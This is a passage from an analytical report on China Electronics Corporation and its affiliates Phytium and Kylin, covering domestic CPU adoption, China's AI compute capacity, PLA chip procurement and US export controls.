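CEC has also partnered with Huawei, which competes with Phytium in processors. *Huawei and China-Backed PC Builder to Unify Ecosystem with Blacklisted Phytium CPUs*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that the two groups would create a shared software and hardware ecosystem called Penteng. The name combines Kunpeng, Huawei's processor line, and Feiteng, Phytium's Chinese name. Both lines use Arm's instruction set, so a developer who adapts a program for one has done most of the work of adapting it for the other.

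Phytium benefits because Huawei's larger following attracts developers whose programs can then run on Phytium's chips. But customers can also leave Phytium more easily, because an office with all its software on Phytium machines could buy Kunpeng ones next time and keep most of its programs.

### What the 61% measures

Domestic processors won 61% of China's public-sector desktop PC purchases in 2025, but only about 20% of its overall CPU market, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. In *CPU self-sufficiency*, Sinolytics's Xie (2026) names Hygon, which makes x86 processors under licence from AMD, and Huawei's Kunpeng as the main winners. Xie attributes their lead to better performance, more mature software and wider acceptance among buyers, and mentions Phytium only as another company that uses Arm's instruction set.

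The gap between 61% and 20% suggests that domestic processors sell much less well to buyers outside the state. If the public sector made up a quarter of the market and both percentages had the same base, public bodies would buy 25 of every 100 processors, about 15 of them domestic. The whole market would include 20 domestic processors, leaving about 5 among the other 75, or roughly 6%.

The result depends on the share of processors that public bodies are assumed to buy. If they bought only a tenth, domestic processors would make up about 15% of other buyers' purchases. Public bodies could not buy more than a third of all processors, because their purchases of domestic processors alone would then exceed 20% of the market.

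However, the two percentages may well have different bases. The 61% covers desktop PCs, while the overall market may include laptops and servers. The Sinolytics chart lists two sources, the government's procurement website and the brokerage Donghai Securities, but does not show which figure came from which. One percentage could be based on the number of machines and the other on their value. The 6% therefore illustrates how a protected market can raise the national average, but it is too uncertain to cite as an estimate.

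Even the 61% measures only what officials bought under rules that favoured domestic chips. It does not show that they would have chosen those chips freely or that the computers are harder to attack. The share was also still well below 100% two years after the first approved list. Purchases by bodies outside the guidelines and exceptions for software that runs only on Intel machines may each explain part of the remainder.

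For CEC, the figure is even weaker evidence because the main winners are other companies. Phytium's reported total of 10 million processors shows it has a market, but Kylin may be the safer business because it can supply the operating system for Kunpeng and Hygon computers as well as Phytium ones.

### Did US controls cause the switch?

Some analysts blame the US government for China's turn to domestic products. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, makes this case in *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, and they resisted because foreign ones were better. The export controls that began in 2022 gave the companies a reason of their own to switch, since they could now lose their foreign supply. Chinese chipmakers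 gained customers whose needs they could plan around.

CSIS's figures are strongest for chipmaking equipment, where Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose from 10–15% before the controls tightened to 35% in 2025. The results for chips are weaker, with China supplying about 30% of its own consumption in 2025 against an official target of 70%. CSIS concedes that there are no comprehensive data on the pace of the change.

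CEC's history shows that the self-sufficiency policy is older than the export controls. Fan (2016) reports in *China's largest IT company is key to national security* that Rui Xiaowu, then CEC's chairman, said the group had run a "network security systems project" since 2011. He described the resulting system as independent, controllable and able to find, prevent and replace potential risks. This is the company's own account, and a network security project need not have involved replacing Intel's processors. There is firmer evidence from 2014, when the government began to encourage purchases of domestic processors and CEC helped found Phytium, which Washington restricted seven years later.

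So the controls did not start the policy. CSIS calls the drive for self-reliance "long-standing" and claims only that the controls sped the policy up. Some evidence supports this, although the pressure began before 2022. FutureLogic dates the real urgency to April 2018, when a US ban brought the telecoms company ZTE close to collapse. Lim cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials accelerated their replacement plans in 2021, after US sanctions had hurt Huawei. Fear of losing Intel was already part of the case for CEC's cloud in 2020.

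The size of the speed-up is much harder to establish. Gao Dan, a manager at the Chinese consultancy CCID, told Fan in 2020 that domestic operating systems had grown from 1.6% of the market in 2014 to 15.8% in 2019. Their share therefore rose rapidly before the 2022 controls, but two data points cannot show whether the pace changed after the ZTE ban. Domestic processors seem to have gained share later. FutureLogic put x86 chips at 96.4% of China's server market around 2020, though this figure includes Chinese x86 designs and so understates the domestic share.

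CSIS's explanation also fits private companies better than government offices. The 2022 controls covered advanced AI chips and manufacturing equipment, not the Intel desktops used in ordinary offices. Government offices stopped buying those desktops because of a Chinese purchasing rule. Fear of future US restrictions may have led officials to write that rule sooner, but worries about back doors could have done so too.

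Private buyers would be a better test, because they are freer to weigh the risk of being cut off from foreign chips against those chips' price and speed. If that risk were driving the switch in CPUs, domestic processors' share of private purchases should be rising too. A share near 6% would suggest that few private buyers had acted on the risk. Determining whether US pressure changed the trend would require yearly figures for public and private buyers, calculated on the same base and starting before 2018.

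## From domestic processors to capacity for advanced AI

Even if every private company in China switched to domestic CPUs, the country might still need foreign hardware to build advanced AI, which depends mainly on accelerators and the memory, networks and software that go with them. CEC's affiliates supply little of this. Most of the domestic supply comes from Huawei, SMIC and a few other companies.

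### What AI needs besides CPUs

Developers train a model by feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the parameters unchanged. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), while a smaller finished model can run on one.

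The table lists the main Chinese suppliers. The accelerator designers are in the same order as in *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

| Requirement | Main Chinese suppliers | Contribution of CEC's affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Huawei, then Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin | Phytium says it makes AI processors, but it is not a leading supplier |
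| Advanced fabrication | SMIC | Empyrean sells some of the design software |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT and XMC | No leading role |
| Networking between accelerators | Huawei | No leading role |
| Software for programming accelerators | Huawei and other accelerator designers | Kylin supplies the operating system underneath |
| CPUs to manage the machines | Huawei and Hygon | Phytium |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly. The processor must read a model's parameters from memory each time the model produces a token, a small piece of text. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT accelerators have the same computing chip, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, but their memory differs. The 950PR, which probably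 uses a slower kind of memory, reads 1.6 terabytes per second and could therefore produce at most 23 tokens a second for a single user. The 950DT, with high-bandwidth memory, reads 4 terabytes per second and could produce at most 57.

During training, thousands of accelerators split the work and constantly exchange results, so delays in moving data leave chips idle. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 accelerators across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch AI considers connecting chips the area where Huawei competes best.

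Software is a weaker point. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese accelerators as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The software adapted to Phytium's CPUs does not solve this problem, because it still needs separate work to run on an accelerator.

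### Training models and running them on government clouds

CEC can play a larger part in running models for the state. A ministry that wants AI to search its files needs a finished model, a few accelerators and secure data storage. CEC's cloud business already rents government customers machines that use Phytium's CPUs and Kylin's operating system. A 70-gigabyte model would fit on one Ascend 950PR, which has 128 gigabytes of memory, but serving a whole ministry would take more chips. CEC would probably have to buy the accelerators from Huawei or another designer.

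*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, by CSET researcher Bresnick (2026), cites reports that Chinese officials have told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference but are considering whether to allow Nvidia's H200 for advanced research. Government clouds are an obvious market for the accelerators that passed the state security evaluation in May 2026.

A government cloud could therefore have Chinese CPUs, accelerators and software and still run a model trained on American chips. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, trained its models on Nvidia hardware. China could run such a model independently because no foreign government can switch off a copy already in the country, but training its successor might still require foreign chips.

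The scale is also very different. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek's parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, had acquired more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022. Only four other companies in China had that many.

Bresnick notes that Zhipu AI, a Chinese startup, has released a model trained on domestically produced chips, so such training is possible. It is harder to determine how many of these chips China can make, and at what cost.

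### How much computing power China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's total. By specification, Huawei's Ascend 950 does about a seventh as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's B300. To compare total output, Epoch AI converts every chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a model that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's production comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the extremes of the estimate, the figure reaches 6%.

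Bresnick gives a figure below 1%, but he counts only Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all its US competitors. Neither figure covers all of China, since Cambricon and others also make accelerators.

Huawei's output also depends partly on foreign memory. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 includes 430,000 older Ascend 910C chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and 80,000 newer chips with smuggled memory, which together make up about a third of Huawei's total. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

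Moving production to China has reduced performance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that on Huawei's roadmap, the new chip for 2026 is less powerful than the company's previous best. According to Epoch AI, the likely reason is that many of the 910C's computing dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 relies much more on SMIC. Huawei also cut the area of each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres.

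Smaller dies help because a single defect can ruin a die. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of the larger dies would have no defects, against 45% of the smaller ones. Huawei gets more working chips from each wafer, but each chip is less powerful. Phytium probably faced a similar loss of performance when it could no longer use TSMC.

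TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether China could make up for the export limits if SMIC doubled its wafer production and Huawei combined small dies with advanced packaging. This could give Chinese companies large volumes at reasonable yields. But if memory is still the main bottleneck, as Epoch AI argues, extra wafers from SMIC would not produce many more finished accelerators that need high-bandwidth memory.

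*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), by two Epoch AI analysts, uses satellite images to study Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. From the size and number of the cooling units, it estimates that four AI buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. It then uses Huawei's sales figures, with a four-month delay for installation, to estimate that the three buildings already operating held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

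Satellite images show cooling equipment but not the chips inside, so the estimate ranges widely, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Nearly all of Horinger's chips are 910Cs, and a teardown of that model found computing dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Like the Tianhe-3 supercomputer with its Phytium processors, Horinger seems to combine Chinese design with foreign manufacturing.

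Still, even with only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, Horinger has far more than High-Flyer owned in 2022, and enough accelerators for a large training run if Huawei can get them to work together efficiently. The gap with the United States limits the number and size of China's large training runs more than its ability to train advanced models at all.

### What the Chinese military buys

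CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) addresses a narrower question, which chips and AI products the PLA tries to buy. It identifies 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips among 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. The American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi designed nearly all of these chips. The report identifies no orders for high-end AI chips from Phytium, Huawei, Sugon, Sunway or Hygon.

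The contract records were good evidence that the PLA could still buy American chips, but weaker evidence about Phytium, which mainly sells CPUs. The search was for AI chips, so it would not have counted the Phytium processors in the military's aerodynamics supercomputer. The contracts were also small, averaging four chips each, so they provide little evidence of how the PLA equips large computing centres. The records predate both Phytium's listing and the broad chip controls of October 2022.

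*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, for technologies ranging from language models to drones. CETC won 90, the most of any state-owned company. An analyst who confused CETC with CEC would wrongly identify CEC as the PLA's leading state-owned AI supplier.

CEC is not among the five state-owned groups that McFaul and colleagues discuss as leading suppliers, each with at least 26 contracts. But they count seven defence groups near the top, so CEC's absence from the discussion does not show that it won few contracts. Their method could also miss some of CEC's business. They credited a contract to a parent only if the winner named that parent on its website, and they classed companies reporting no state ownership as "nontraditional vendors". An affiliate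 in which CEC held a minority stake could easily fall into that group. The notices also do not show every component, so a CETC system with Phytium processors would count only for CETC.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET report, draws on more than 9,000 PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 and finds the PLA experimenting with AI for decision-making, surveillance, targeting and cyber operations. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The report does not count requests by technology and leaves most semiconductor requests to later studies, so it cannot show what share of the PLA's chips is Chinese.

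In April, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reported hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. One PLA laboratory wanted sixteen Nvidia H100s in May 2025 to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Another unit wanted to rent time on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips. But many of the documents required domestic technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess how widely the PLA uses American chips.

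On paper, about 21 Ascend 910Cs would match those sixteen H100s, and Huawei had sold some 900,000 910Cs by March 2026, so a national shortage alone is unlikely to explain the request. The laboratory may have preferred Nvidia's software, or had existing programs that needed it. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China (*How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, 2026) that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, with millions to spare. "Millions to spare" looks exaggerated, because Huawei makes 1.5 million chips a year and Chinese companies want them too, but China could easily fill the small orders in the public records.

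Public records also leave out classified purchases, and a request or even an award does not prove delivery. In 2022 the company Sitonholy won a 780,000-yuan contract to supply accelerators to a PLA unit, but The Wire China could not establish whether it delivered them. Sellers can also obscure what they are selling. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), which covers Chinese universities and research institutes, describes restricted Nvidia chips inside large orders for many products, often from regional resellers with no established licence to sell them. These gaps could hide purchases of Phytium's chips as well as Nvidia's.

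### Controls on companies and controls on technology

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has controlled advanced chips and chipmaking equipment by their technical characteristics, regardless of which Chinese company wants them, in addition to listing companies. CSET had proposed such controls for chips a few months earlier in *Silicon Twist*. None of the 97 chips was likely to have needed a licence, and none of the seven companies that supplied them was on a US list. CSET judged that controls on particular users were probably insufficient.

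For a listing to work, officials must identify the right company. They identified Phytium, whose chips appeared in published military research. Intermediaries are much harder to find. The Commerce Department did not sanction Sitonholy until two years after its winning bid. A listing must also cut off supply. Phytium lost TSMC as a supplier, but a less cautious company might have kept supplying it.

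The case for listings is weakest on substitution, because some former Phytium engineers seem to have returned to Alchip through startups. The military benefit is also unproven, since a weapons laboratory needs few processors and Phytium kept selling them. Supporters can fairly reply that delay is valuable too. The US government stalled Phytium's 7-nanometre chip just before production without stopping ordinary trade with the rest of China.

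Controls on technology avoid the problem of new company names, but they depend on China being unable to replace what it loses. CEC's record partly supports that assumption. Phytium's most likely alternative to TSMC was a Chinese foundry with an older process, and Empyrean's software still covers only part of processor design. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain limited to roughly 5-nanometre technology until at least the end of the decade.

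The controlled technology must also be necessary for whatever Washington wants to prevent. CEC's case is much less helpful here, because the best-documented military use of Phytium's processors was in a supercomputer for aerodynamics, which a control on AI accelerators alone would have missed. Bresnick, who supports strict controls, accepts that some military AI, particularly image recognition, does not necessarily need advanced chips. He sees the controls as a way to gain time and acknowledges that smuggling is widespread.

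Broad controls also do more economic harm. In 2022 CSET warned that a complete embargo on AI chips could do catastrophic damage to the US semiconductor industry, since China bought about a quarter of the world's supply. Another objection is that controls push China to replace foreign chips sooner. Bresnick replies that Beijing expects to lose access at any time and will subsidise its own industry anyway. CEC's history partly supports him, because the drive to replace foreign processors began before the 2022 controls.

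Remote computing created a gap in both kinds of control, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent one abroad. Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba trained models this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt. Data centres that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

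Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of linked chips, which would exceed the threshold. A customer that wanted only sixteen chips would fall far below it, although other restrictions might still apply.

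The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to other users. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The rule matters for CEC because it does not depend on lists or ownership stakes. Although CEC is not on the Entity List, the rule would apply if its cloud business rented enough American computing power abroad, because CEC is headquartered in China. The tighter presumption for foundries similarly applies to startups with former Phytium engineers if they order sufficiently advanced chips. But the rule does not stop CEC from running a finished model in China on Chinese-made Huawei accelerators, which is the kind of AI service it is best placed to sell.
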